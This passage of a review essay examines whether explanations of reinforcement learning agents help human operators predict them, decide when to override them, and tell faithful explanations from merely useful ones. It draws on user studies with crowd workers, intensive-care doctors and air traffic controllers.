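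In a simple grid world, computer models of the two ways of thinking correctly predicted 78 or 100 percent of the test actions from the summary designed for them, but only 11 or 22 percent from the other summary. According to Huber and colleagues, people's predictions also improved when the summary suited their way of thinking, but people seem to think differently in different settings. A set of clips that makes the robot's corridor behaviour obvious to one viewer could therefore mislead another.

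A summary can include more than one kind of moment to reduce these errors. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an experiment that compared summaries based on one criterion with summaries that combined several. Huber and colleagues report that such summaries helped people recognise where an agent spent most of its time and where it needed more training. To compare two robots, it makes more sense to show states where they act differently, as *I Don't Think So* suggests, even if those states aren't the most critical.

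### Which of these results concern critical states?

In most of the prediction experiments, researchers did not choose scenes for their criticality. Anderson and colleagues chose decision points for a mix of variety and similarity. Half of Madumal and colleagues' test clips showed behaviour that an earlier explanation covered, and the other half required people to combine several explanations. These experiments are therefore evidence about explanations of an agent's decisions in general, and their effect on prediction could be larger or smaller in critical states.

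The HIGHLIGHTS experiments showed participants critical states but asked about the agent as a whole, namely which agent plays better and what matters to it. They provide good evidence that people judge an agent's ability and goals better after seeing it in important states than after seeing it at random moments. They don't show whether people could predict what the agent would do in the next important state. The algorithm also selected the states using the network's outputs, and nobody checked whether they were truly critical.

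A direct test would select scenes by true criticality, ask people to predict the agent's next action, and compare groups with and without an explanation. It would also need critical scenes in which the agent makes a mistake, because people can usually guess what a competent agent will do. For the warehouse robot, these could be scenes with ledges that have no yellow tape.

Suppose a test has 20 scenes in which the robot avoids a ledge and five in which it drives over one. Without an explanation, people correctly predict 95 percent of the avoidances and 10 percent of the falls, for an overall accuracy of 78 percent. An explanation that raises accuracy on the falls to 60 percent would raise overall accuracy only to 88 percent. Researchers would have to report the two groups separately to show that people had gone from missing nearly every fall to predicting most of them.

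## Do explanations help operators decide when to rely on the agent and when to step in?

An operator who can predict the robot's next move still has to decide whether to allow it. Either choice can be a mistake, so researchers who want to measure appropriate reliance have to count four outcomes: accepting a good move, accepting a bad move, overriding a good move, and overriding a bad move.

### Four outcomes and what they cost

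Suppose an operator supervises the warehouse robot as it makes 100 decisions, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. The table shows what the operator does with and without explanations (all figures are illustrative).

| Outcome | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right action | 70 | 78 |
| Overrides a right action (needless override) | 10 | 2 |
| Overrides a wrong action | 12 | 5 |
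| Accepts a wrong action (missed error) | 8 | 15 |
| Correct decisions in total | 82 | 83 |
| Cost, at 10 per missed error and 1 per needless override | 90 | 152 |

The explanations slightly increase the number of correct decisions, but the operator misses 15 errors instead of 8, and the penalty for wrong decisions rises from 90 to 152. The explanations do harm whenever a missed error is penalized more than about 1.14 times as heavily as a needless override.

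In this example, the explanations made the operator more trusting but worse at telling right actions from wrong ones. Without explanations, the operator accepted 87.5 percent of the right actions and 40 percent of the wrong ones, a gap of 47.5 percentage points. With them, the operator accepted 97.5 and 75 percent, a gap of 22.5 points. The explanations would have looked successful in a study that measured only trust, or how often people accepted the agent's actions.

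A fixed penalty of 10 is also a simplification, because going straight in the corridor loses 0.2 points and turning right at the ledge loses 19. An explanation that helps the operator catch trivial errors in the corridor but distracts them from the ledge could still raise an unweighted score. To avoid this, researchers can penalize each missed error by the return it loses, estimated in a simulator, and each needless override by the delay it causes.

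These costs also determine how suspicious an operator should be before stepping in. Let p be the probability that the robot's action is wrong, L the loss from a missed error and C the cost of a needless override. If a justified override costs nothing, stepping in is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (L + C).

With C = 1, the operator should stop the robot at the ledge if the probability of an error is above 5 percent, but in the corridor only if it is above 83 percent.

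### Showing people the agent's critical states

Huang and colleagues proposed preparing operators for this decision by showing them, before they supervise an agent, what it does in the states it treats as critical. When operators later face a situation they consider critical, they can check whether the agent handled a similar one in the examples. If it did, they should leave the agent alone. If the examples included nothing similar, the agent may not recognise that the situation is critical, and operators should take over.

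This depends on which situations the operator considers similar. Someone who has seen the robot avoid taped ledges may not think of an untaped ledge as different.

In their first experiment, Huang and colleagues recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. It went as follows:

1. Participants looked at six scenes from Pong and said whether it was critical to take a particular action in each.
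2. They saw a set of critical states, supposedly from a trained agent, with the agent's actions. The researchers had made the sets by hand. One set was correct, and the others each had one fault, such as a missing critical state, a harmless state presented as critical, or a wrong action. A control group only read that the agent wins 95 percent of its games.
3. They rated their trust in the agent and said whether they would take control from it in each of the six scenes.

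People who had seen a wrong action trusted the agent significantly less than those who had seen the correct set. They were also less willing to use it and more likely to think it needed their help. A missing critical state or a harmless one presented as critical had no significant effect on these ratings. People with these faulty sets wanted to take control somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

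This is a problem for the method because operators are supposed to use missing critical states to judge when to step in. People can see a wrong action on the screen, but they have to work out for themselves that a state is missing. Each group had only about 12 people, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may also have given the agent the benefit of the doubt because Pong is simple.

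Many participants also wanted to take over when they didn't need to. Participants agreed that two of the six scenes were critical and mostly wanted control only in those. But almost half of the people with the correct set still wanted to take over, even though they had seen the agent act correctly in similar states.

The second experiment used two neural networks that had learned to steer a car past slower traffic on a simulated highway. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 steps, while the other had trained for 3,000 and crashed about once every 640. Despite the similar crash rates, the less trained network failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle.

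Huang and colleagues selected the examples by running each network for 10,000 steps and keeping the 10 percent of states with the highest criticality. They sorted these into ten clusters based on how similar the outputs of the network's last hidden layer were, and showed the most critical state from each. Sixty people took part in three groups. One group saw these critical states, another saw randomly chosen states and the third watched a one-minute video. Everyone judged both networks and rated how likely they would be to take control in nine scenes, seven of them critical.

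People who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the weaker network than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no significant difference. Trust ratings showed the same trend, but it was not significant.

This is good evidence that critical states help people tell a better agent from a worse one with similar average performance, but weaker evidence that they help people choose when to step in. The statistical test combined all seven critical scenes, so it can't show whether people recognised where the weaker network would fail or just distrusted it in general. The group with critical states was also less inclined than the others to take control from either network. Huang and colleagues interpret this as greater trust, but the weaker network fails in at least two of the test scenes, where not taking over would mean missing an error.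 Participants only said what they would do, so they didn't experience the delay from a needless takeover or the crash from a missed error.

### When conditions change

A robot's recorded runs, however well selected, may contain nothing like the situation in which it will fail. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) try to fill this gap by showing how the agent behaves in unfamiliar states. They run the agent in its usual environment and pause it at a random moment. A second policy then steers it to a state it rarely visits and hands back control, and the researchers record what the agent does next. Every state in these videos is possible because the agent reaches it through ordinary moves. A developer could test the warehouse robot this way by steering it into a newly opened aisle in a simulator and then returning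 control to its own policy.

Frost and colleagues tested the method on Mechanical Turk with an agent that has to reach a goal in a grid of four connected rooms. Participants watched ten videos of the agent, which showed random runs, runs with critical states (those where the policy's entropy was lowest) or the new counterfactual runs. In one task, the agent started from a room where it usually failed, and participants picked which of three videos showed its real behaviour. In another, they predicted whether the agent would reach the goal.

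| Videos shown | Recognised the agent's behaviour | Predicted success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4.0% | 63.2% |
| Critical states | 14.6% | 64.1% |
| Counterfactual runs | 36.4% | 69.0% |

In the recognition task, people who saw the counterfactual runs did significantly better than the other two groups, but only about as well as guessing, which would give 33.3 percent. Those other groups, with ten people each, did far worse than chance. They had only seen the agent start in the room where it had trained and usually succeeded, and one of the wrong options showed an agent that always reached the goal. Presumably many of them chose that one. Frost and colleagues noticed that participants often assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere.

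People who watched real recordings of the agent, including its critical moments, formed a wrong expectation of what it would do in other situations. An operator with the same expectation would accept the robot's action when they should override it.

The groups did not differ significantly in the prediction task. Each of the two agents in that task could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the scenes were spread evenly over the rooms, someone who always answered "fail" would have been right about 75 percent of the time, more often than any group was.

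The method also had help from a second policy, which the researchers programmed by hand to be able to reach every part of the grid. A developer may not have such a policy. In a real warehouse, someone would have to decide which unfamiliar situations to try, and might not think of removing the tape.

### Intensive-care doctors

Participants in these experiments had no training in the task. Trained operators usually have their own plan before they see the agent's, which could make an explanation less influential or easier to check.

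In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied 86 intensive-care doctors who treated sepsis, a life-threatening condition caused by infection. The doctors chose hourly doses of fluid and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Their advice came from the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that does not use a deep network. It sorts patients into 750 groups with similar measurements and recommends doses for each group.

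Each doctor used a computer to prescribe doses for 16 patients, and the results include only the last 12. For some patients the doctors saw only the medical data. For others they also saw what doses other doctors had given, the system's recommendation, or the recommendation with an explanation. Nobody knows the best dose for such patients, so the researchers measured how much each kind of information changed the prescriptions.

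The recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres per hour without an explanation and 85 with one. The average shift in the vasopressor dose was the same in both cases. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice.

The explanation was weak. It listed the five measurements in which the patient was closest to the group's average, which shows why the system put the patient in that group but not why it recommended that dose. Some doctors said the listed measurements made little physiological sense. The explanations could also have had an effect without changing how closely doctors followed the advice on average, if they followed good advice more closely and bad advice less.

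To separate these possibilities, researchers need to know which advice is bad. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) controlled this in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, using a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. Each of 38 doctors treated six patients, receiving safe advice for four and unsafe advice (an extreme overdose or underdose) for two. The researchers invented all the advice and explanations, so no deep network or other learned system produced them. After seeing the advice, the doctors said whether they would stop the system if it were about to give the dose automatically.

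The doctors stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92 percent for unsafe advice because it includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Doctors with less than five years of intensive-care experience asked for a second opinion in 70 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for more experienced doctors. Asking for help is a sensible alternative to accepting or overriding the advice, but it protects the patient only if a colleague is available in time and spots the error.

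These results don't show whether the explanations helped, because every doctor saw explanations with every recommendation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) looked for indirect evidence in the eye movements of the 19 doctors in the study whose tracking glasses worked. The doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the difference came from looks at the recommendation. Each of the four explanations received an average of 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. That difference was not significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real one.

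Nagendran and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that explanations protect doctors from bad advice. But each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they couldn't have revealed which it was. One explanation described in words how much higher the recommended dose's Q-value was than those of the alternatives, and this gap is a measure of criticality. A doctor who read the same sentence next to a normal dose and a dangerous one would have been right to ignore it. The experiment shows that doctors can often recognise an extreme dose from their own knowledge. It is still unknown whether a faithful explanation would help them catch a subtler error.

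### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers have less time than the doctors did, and they too can have good reasons to disagree with the advice. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the data of 32. In a radar simulator, an automated agent proposed a new heading whenever two aircraft were going to come too close.

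The proposals came from three sources. One imitated the individual controller's habits, and another was a neural network trained on the whole group's solutions. The third was a reinforcement learning agent that used Q-learning to adjust the settings of a geometric formula for keeping aircraft apart. Westin and colleagues don't describe that agent as a deep network.

Controllers saw each proposal with one of three levels of explanation: a line showing the proposed heading, the line with a diagram of the headings and speeds to avoid, or the line and diagram with a short text that included the planned distance between the aircraft. Overall, the level of explanation had no significant effect on how controllers responded. Their responses depended more on whether the proposal resembled what they would have done themselves.

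The average seems to combine opposite reactions. More explanation tended to leave a controller's response unchanged or make it more favourable when the reinforcement learning system planned a distance close to the one the controller preferred, but tended to make it less favourable when the planned distance was further from that preference. Many of these differences were not significant, and the groups had only seven or nine people each.

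Westin and colleagues argue that an explanation should support an informed decision, which doesn't always mean accepting the advice. This seems right, since a controller who learns that two aircraft will pass closer than expected has a reason to change the heading. But the experiment measured agreement and changes to the proposals, not whether controllers caught dangerous advice, so we can't tell which changes were appropriate.

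Hurter, Degas and colleagues compared three levels of explanation for a conflict-resolution algorithm in a similar study of 10 experts and 11 students, *Examining decision-making in air traffic control*. They concluded that explanations are not always necessary.

Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, asked eight licensed air traffic controllers when they would want an explanation from an AI system. The researchers described a busy sector in which the system proposes to turn one aircraft and change another's altitude, and went through 11 purposes an explanation might serve. The system was imaginary, so the answers show what controllers expect to need.

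All eight participants wanted explanations for writing a report afterwards, and seven wanted them for justifying a decision to a supervisor. Seven did not need an explanation when the advice matched their own assessment. When they disagreed with the advice, half wanted one, and the rest didn't or were undecided. Five thought explanations were unnecessary when they doubted the system. One reason was that a controller who distrusts the system will distrust its explanations too.

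The controllers also ranked the purposes by importance. Safety tended to come first, and reports and communication with supervisors came last, but with so few people the differences were not statistically significant. They therefore wanted explanations most consistently for the tasks that mattered least to them while directing traffic. For live work, they suggested a "Why?" button, a few keywords or highlighted aircraft on the radar screen. They preferred to study longer explanations afterwards.

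### Little time and rare errors

The doctors in the simulated ward had no time limit, and those in the eye-tracking analysis took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient, but an operator at the ledge may have only a few seconds. Experiments for such operators therefore need a deadline and should count an override that comes too late as a missed error.

Errors were also far more common in the ward than they would be with any system a hospital would want to use, with one recommendation in three unsafe. The doctors stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 44 of the 152 safe ones, so more than half of their interventions were justified. If only one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and the doctors behaved the same way, about one intervention in 36 would be justified. Their behavior would probably change, though, because after dozens of needless interventions a doctor might stop looking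 for errors and miss the next one.

The error rate can change which behaviour looks best. With a penalty of 10 points for each missed error and 1 for each needless override, the doctors' decisions in the ward would add up to about 174 points. Stopping every recommendation would have added up to only 152, although it would have made the system useless. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe, the penalty per 100 recommendations would be about 30 points for the doctors' behaviour and 99 for stopping everything. Researchers who use penalty-weighted scores should therefore recalculate them for the error rate expected in practice.

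Researchers understandably make errors this common in experiments because rare errors take longer to study. If one in 100 recommendations had been unsafe, Festor and colleagues would have needed 7,600 cases to observe 76 unsafe ones. At 5.4 minutes per case, doctors would have spent about 680 hours.

Crowd workers make large experiments affordable, but they are questionable substitutes for operators. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that crowd workers probably have little experience with reinforcement learning and little time to study an agent carefully. They also have no professional responsibility for the outcome and, having only just learned the task, have little besides the explanation to go on. An explanation that helps them might add nothing for a doctor who already recognises a dangerous dose. Another explanation might help an expert more, because the expert may understand a detail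 that a crowd worker would overlook. Experiments with crowd workers can reveal general habits, such as assuming that an agent that is competent in one room will be competent in the next, but the size of an effect needs testing with the people who will do the job.

### A warning or a reason?

If explanations so rarely improve operators' decisions, operators may need different information. By the formula above, they need to know how likely the agent's action is to be wrong and how much would be lost if it were. An uncertainty estimate addresses the first, and a measure of criticality the second. An explanation such as "the robot is reacting to the tape" provides neither directly, so the operator has to spend time working out what it implies.

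Developers can also test a warning more easily than a reason. They can run the agent in a simulator, count the warning's misses and false alarms, and weight each by the harm it would do before any operator sees the warning. Festor and colleagues mention uncertainty-aware models, alongside explanations, as a possible way to help users recognise flawed advice. In the earlier experiment, the AI Clinician's doses came with no indication of certainty. Nagendran and colleagues think doctors might have followed the doses more closely with one, but that would be an improvement only if the doses were good.

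A useful warning would have to combine criticality and uncertainty. Criticality alone would trigger it at every ledge, including the many that the robot handles correctly. With uncertainty alone, it would go off in the corridor whenever the robot was uncertain whether to go left or straight, even though the choice hardly matters there.

The main objection to relying on warnings is that they often depend on the same network that makes the errors. If the network doesn't detect a ledge, the operator may get no warning of it, and most losses in Beamrider happened without an unusually high proxy value. Knowing the reason for the agent's behavior in advance can help in such cases. An operator who knows that the robot follows the tape will watch it closely at a ledge without tape, even when the display shows no danger.

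Some evidence supports this use of explanations. Participants studied the explanation in advance in both the driving experiment by Huang and colleagues and the experiment where generated scenes helped people spot a faulty Space Invaders agent. Controllers told Fennedy and colleagues that explanations had been very important in their own training, where instructors could pause a simulation to discuss it. None of this shows that operators remember an explanation and act on it when they encounter a critical state weeks later that hasn't been flagged.

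Giving a reason can also make a warning easier to act on. An alarm signals that something may be wrong but doesn't show the operator where to look or which way to steer, and a hasty override can be a mistake. The words "edge on the right" take little time to read and let the operator check the claim against the camera image. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) reports a similar benefit for chest X-rays, where readers can compare the explanation with the image. However, interpreting X-rays is a different task from supervising a moving robot and usually leaves more time for checking.

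It therefore seems best to give most operators detailed reasons during training and after incidents, and a warning with a few words of explanation during live work. This makes accurate training especially important, because an operator who has learned a false reason may step in later than one who received no explanation.

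## Can fidelity and usefulness be measured separately?

An operator may step in too late because the explanation of the agent's action was false, or because it was true and the operator misunderstood it. Researchers who only count good decisions can't tell these cases apart. They also can't tell whether a helpful explanation helped because it was true.

### Four combinations

An explanation can be faithful or not, and useful or not. All four combinations occur with reinforcement learning agents.

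| | Useful for the task | Not useful for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Reward bars display the agent's own estimates, and they helped people describe how an agent in a strategy game made its decisions. | A statement of the next action is true, but people who read it identified an agent's goal hardly more often than by guessing. |
| Unfaithful | Fewer than one in five of the altered Space Invaders scenes produced the intended action, but such scenes helped people find a faulty agent. | "The robot keeps left because the floor ends" is false if the robot follows the yellow tape, and it gives a supervisor no reason to watch a new ledge without tape. |

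An explanation's place in the table depends on the task. For instance, the statement of the next action would be perfect if people only had to predict that action.

User studies alone often can't show whether an explanation is faithful to the agent's network. Participants who saw SARFA saliency maps identified the agent's goal in 22.5 percent of cases. The maps may have misrepresented the network, or participants may have misread accurate maps.

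### Why neither virtue proves the other

Even when a map correctly highlights the tape, a supervisor may wrongly assume that the robot recognises the edge, because a person would look for the edge there. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes the same problem with image classifiers. People accept a map as correct when it highlights the object they would have used themselves, even if the network used something else.

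A false explanation can help people predict an agent's action by stating it. Suppose a display reads, "The robot will go left because its left wheel is newer." The wheel has nothing to do with the choice, but readers will still correctly predict that the robot goes left.

A false explanation can also help by making people careful. A false warning that the camera lens is dirty might lead an operator to look at the floor, notice the missing tape and stop the robot. Even the belief that a computer is helping can change performance. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), people worked better and faster with a fake AI system, although the researchers had told them to expect it to perform poorly.

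### Which virtue should come first?

Jacovi and Goldberg hold that researchers must judge fidelity without asking people whether an explanation is good. They also rule out using correct answers supplied by people, because a wrong decision needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one does. If a robot drove over a ledge, for example, a test that rewarded explanations for mentioning the drop would penalise a true account of why the robot did so.

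Arguably, highlights on a picture mean nothing until someone interprets them. Shanklin and colleagues point out that Jacovi and Goldberg themselves proposed, in another paper, that explanations should be faithful to the causes people read into them. Researchers can test this without relying on anyone's approval of the explanation. They can ask operators what they take the highlighted tape to mean, then remove the tape in a simulator and check from the robot's behaviour whether that interpretation is correct.

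Gyevnar and Towers reason that explanations are meant to inform people, so researchers should judge them by their "actionability", their ability to affect or change what people do. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) attribute a related view to Doshi-Velez and Kim, who argued in 2017 that researchers should test explanations by how well they meet their end goal of helping users understand a model.

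However, a persuasive false explanation also changes what people do. Gyevnar and Towers warn that someone with a strong but incorrect belief about an agent may be worse off than someone without an explanation. They can also reply that their tasks have right answers, so an explanation that misleads people will lower their scores. But this reply works only for the situations in the test. If every ledge in the test has tape, people who believe that the robot avoids the drop, when it actually avoids the tape, will still do very well.

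Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that people can read directly when the stakes are high. According to Jacovi and Goldberg's summary of her argument, such models should give more faithful explanations than methods that explain an opaque model afterwards. In the warehouse, a decision tree would control the robot, so the explanation would have no separate network to misrepresent.

Jacovi and Goldberg object that a model's readability is itself a claim that needs testing. Many researchers thought attention mechanisms, which weight the parts of a text inside a language-processing network, were readable in themselves until later studies cast doubt on what the weights revealed. Rudin's defenders could reply that a tree is different because its rules are the computation. That seems right about fidelity, but it doesn't make the tree useful. An operator would learn nothing from a tree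 whose first rule tests "feature 13", even though the tree is completely faithful. Performance may also suffer, as it did with the trees that imitated the LunarLander agents.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the two kinds of test measure different things. A user study shows whether an explanation helped participants in the scenes they saw, while a fidelity test gives some reason to rely on the explanation in other scenes. This matters for rare failures that no group of participants could watch often enough.

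### Placebo explanations

The simplest experiment compares people who have an explanation with people who have none. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) uses this design, with 37 people in one group and 33 in the other, to test whether explanations help people find the causes of an agent's failures. But the group with explanations could also score higher because it has more to look at, spends longer on each question or expects to do better.

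A placebo explanation controls for such effects because it looks like the real one but contains no information about the agent. Colin and colleagues used this control in an experiment on image classifiers, for which they recruited 1,150 people. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. They did this three times, with different images each time. One group saw only the images and answers. Six groups also saw saliency maps, each group's made by a different method, and a placebo group saw maps of whatever is visually conspicuous, computed without the classifier.

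Colin and colleagues divided each group's accuracy by that of the group without explanations, so a score above 1 means the maps helped. The classifier told huskies from wolves by the background in the first task, distinguished two families of leaves in the second, and often confused two species of fox in the third. The table shows the placebo and four of the methods.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
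|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

In the leaf task, the placebo group did slightly better than the group without explanations, so Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none is too strong. The placebo comparison does show that the maps' benefit in the husky task can't have come merely from having a coloured picture to look at.

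*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports a less flattering result from a similar control. Participants saw an image, a classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heat map. One kind of map came from a program that marks the most prominent object and ignores the classifier. On a mixture of ordinary and manipulated images, people with this map were right 72.1 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent with Grad-CAM and 72.4 percent without a map. On ordinary images alone, all the heat maps seemed to help, including the one that ignored the classifier. Without that control, the researchers might have credited the whole improvement to information about the classifier.

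### Explanations of another agent

Unlike a placebo, an explanation of a similar agent contains real information about the task. Someone who reads that a different robot avoids ledges learns that the warehouse has ledges and that robots usually avoid them, which helps them predict almost any competent robot. The causal graph of StarCraft II may have helped people in the same way. Researchers can estimate how much of the benefit comes from such general knowledge by giving one group an explanation of another agent and presenting it as an explanation of the agent being studied.

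Suppose people predict a robot's actions with the following accuracy (illustrative figures):

| Explanation | Correct predictions | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | – |
| Placebo | 56% | 6 points |
| Another agent's explanation | 58% | 2 points |
| The robot's own explanation | 64% | 6 points |

A study with only the first and last groups would show a gain of 14 points. Six of those points come from having something that looks like an explanation, two from information that would be equally true of another robot, and only six from information specific to this robot.

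Measuring that remainder takes a much larger study. For the standard 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers need about 190 independent predictions per group to detect a rise from 50 to 64 percent, and about 1,030 per group to detect a rise from 58 to 64 percent. Predictions by the same person are not fully independent, so a study that collects several from each person would need more.

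The choice of the other agent also affects the answer. If it works almost like the robot, its explanation is partly true of the robot, and the 6 points are an underestimate. If it behaves very differently, its explanation may mislead people, which makes the real explanation look better than it is. A good pair would be two robots that drive equally well, one reacting to tape and the other to the drop. The test scenes would then have to include ledges without tape, because the robots act alike everywhere else.

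### Explanations with deliberate errors

Researchers can also add errors to a faithful explanation in controlled amounts. For example, they could take a decision tree that controls a robot and change none, a quarter or half of its rules before showing it to people. If the tree helps because it is true, people's predictions of the robot's behavior should become less accurate as more rules are changed. If accuracy stays the same, the benefit must come from something else.

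The altered rule has to be as believable as the true one. If it has the robot steering by the ceiling pattern, people may reject it as absurd, and the experiment measures plausibility again. Replacing "tape" with "railing" would be a fairer test. All versions should also have the same length and layout.

This design needs an agent whose reasons are known, because researchers must know what is true before they can falsify a quarter of an explanation. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) uses a transparent model for a related purpose, to check four automatic fidelity measures against a known correct answer. For a deep network, researchers could plant the reason themselves, as Greydanus and colleagues did with hint pixels.

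### Leaked answers

When the task is to predict the agent's action, an explanation can raise people's scores just by naming the action. Colin and colleagues prevented this by hiding the explanations during the test, so people had to apply what they had learned to new images. This method suits operator training, since operators will later face situations without an explanation. It doesn't work for an explanation that concerns a single decision and that people must see while they answer.

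Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, developed a correction for such cases. A reader, which can be a person or a language model, predicts the answer three times: from the situation and the explanation together, from the situation alone, and from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone is enough, it counts as leaking. The score is then

LAS = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations),

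where the gain is the share of correct predictions with the explanation minus the share without it. Both groups count equally, however many explanations each contains.

Suppose a program explains 100 of the robot's actions, and 80 of the explanations leak the action. For these 80, readers correctly predict the action 60 times without the explanation and 80 times with it, a gain of 25 percentage points. For the other 20, they are right 12 times without it and 11 times with it, a loss of 5 points. Overall accuracy rises by 19 points, from 72 to 91 percent, but the LAS score is only 10 points.

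Even these 10 points may come entirely from leakage. The leaking group is still compared with readers who have no explanation, so naming the action raises its gain. Only the non-leaking group is free of this effect, and the explanations did slight harm there. Reporting the two gains separately would therefore be better than relying on their average.

The correction made a large difference in Hase and colleagues' experiments on language models. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, one program's explanations let a reader predict 99.97 percent of the answers, and human explanations let a reader predict 98.36 percent. After the correction, the two had almost the same score, 4.34 and 4.31 points. Another program's explanations led to 93.72 percent correct predictions but scored −15.83, because the ones that didn't leak the answer tended to mislead the reader.

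Leaking the answer isn't always a fault in an explanation. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leaked the answer about 85 percent of the time in one task and 97 percent in the other, since people naturally mention what they are explaining. An operator usually sees the robot's intended action anyway. But leakage distorts people's opinions of explanations. When Hase and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer, and the ratings did not correlate well with LAS.

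### Simulated readers

An experiment with placebos, swapped explanations and several degrees of error can easily need thousands of answers. A program could provide them cheaply in place of human readers, provided its answers match theirs.

*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* compares 147 people with two simulated readers, one that looks for similar states and one that infers the agent's goal. Each person saw one summary and predicted nine actions.

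| Task and summary | Reader who compares states | Reader who infers the goal | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment, designed for comparing states | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV treatment, designed for inferring the goal | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid world, designed for comparing states | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid world, designed for inferring the goal | 11% | 100% | 37% |

In the treatment task, 78 percent of people described comparing states, and the summary designed for that strategy helped them significantly more. For this task, the simulation correctly predicted which summary would be better but overestimated how well people would do. In the grid world, how well both simulated readers did depended heavily on which summary they received, but people did equally well with either. Although the instructions explained that the agent navigated only by tile colours, some participants thought it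 was heading for the centre of the screen, a mistake neither simulated reader could make.

Language models can take written explanations as input without anyone having to specify how a reader reasons. Hase and colleagues used T5, a language model from 2019, and checked it by making 600 sets of predictions themselves. T5's results agreed fairly well with the researchers' on which explanations leaked the answer (a rank correlation of 0.53) but less well on whether an explanation helped (0.29). Of the 159 explanations that helped T5, only 50 helped the human reader. Most of the others made no difference to the person, often because the person could predict the answer without them.

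People were also systematically better at predicting people's answers, while T5 was better at predicting models' answers. An explanation may therefore be clear to a simulated reader that resembles the agent but not to a person. Newer language models are far more capable than T5, which could make them less like a hurried operator. The same caution applies to the Crafter benchmark, where a language model derived the predictions from each explanation.

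Simulated readers are probably most useful for discarding bad explanations early. If an explanation doesn't help a program with unlimited time predict the robot's behavior, there is reason to doubt that it would help a person. Researchers still have to test an explanation on operators before claiming that it helps them.

### Do fidelity scores predict human results?

Researchers could skip most experiments with people if fidelity scores predicted usefulness. Colin and colleagues compared the usefulness of their six saliency methods with the methods' fidelity scores in a deletion test and found a weak, possibly negative relation. Some of the least useful methods had some of the best scores, and the scores did not explain why every method failed with the foxes.

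The visual similarity of the highlighted regions in the two classes was a much better predictor. A map can correctly mark a fox's ears, but if both species have similar ears, people still don't know what to look for. The warehouse equivalent would be two strips of yellow tape that look nearly the same on a map, although one is beside a drop and the other is on a flat floor.

Colin and colleagues' data don't quite support their warning that a strong focus on fidelity may come at the expense of usefulness. They compared six methods in three tasks, and in one task no method was useful, which leaves a dozen informative data points. The deletion score may also be a poor measure of fidelity, since such scores can depend heavily on what replaces the hidden pixels, as they did in the Atari benchmark. A weak correlation between the score and usefulness could therefore mean that fidelity doesn't help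 people, or that the score doesn't measure fidelity.

Other studies report weak relations too, but most of them compare something else:

- Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, showed 62 people faces with only the most salient 5 to 60 percent of pixels visible. People's accuracy ranked three saliency methods consistently, while the network's own accuracy on the same images did not. But people had to recognise the emotion, not predict the network, and the paper compares rankings without giving a correlation.
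- Nguyen and colleagues found that three automatic scores correlated poorly with the accuracy of people who worked with the classifier. Those scores measure how well a map overlaps with boxes that people drew around the object, which is closer to plausibility than to fidelity.
- *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) reports a rather weak correlation between people's ratings and an automatic fidelity score called ROAD. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) finds a similarly weak relation for counterfactual explanations, even when it combines several automatic scores. Both use people's opinions, not their performance on a task.

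All five studies concern models that make single predictions, and none covers critical states. A search found no study that correlates fidelity scores with human results for reinforcement learning agents, though some experiments include part of what such a study would need. Qian and colleagues report how often each of their surrogates agreed with the agent, but they asked people about only one tree. In *RACCER* (2023), people who saw one method's counterfactual states predicted an agent's actions with 76.2 percent accuracy, which differed significantly from the result for GANterfactual-RL. But with only two methods, any measure on which they differ will appear to correlate with the human result.

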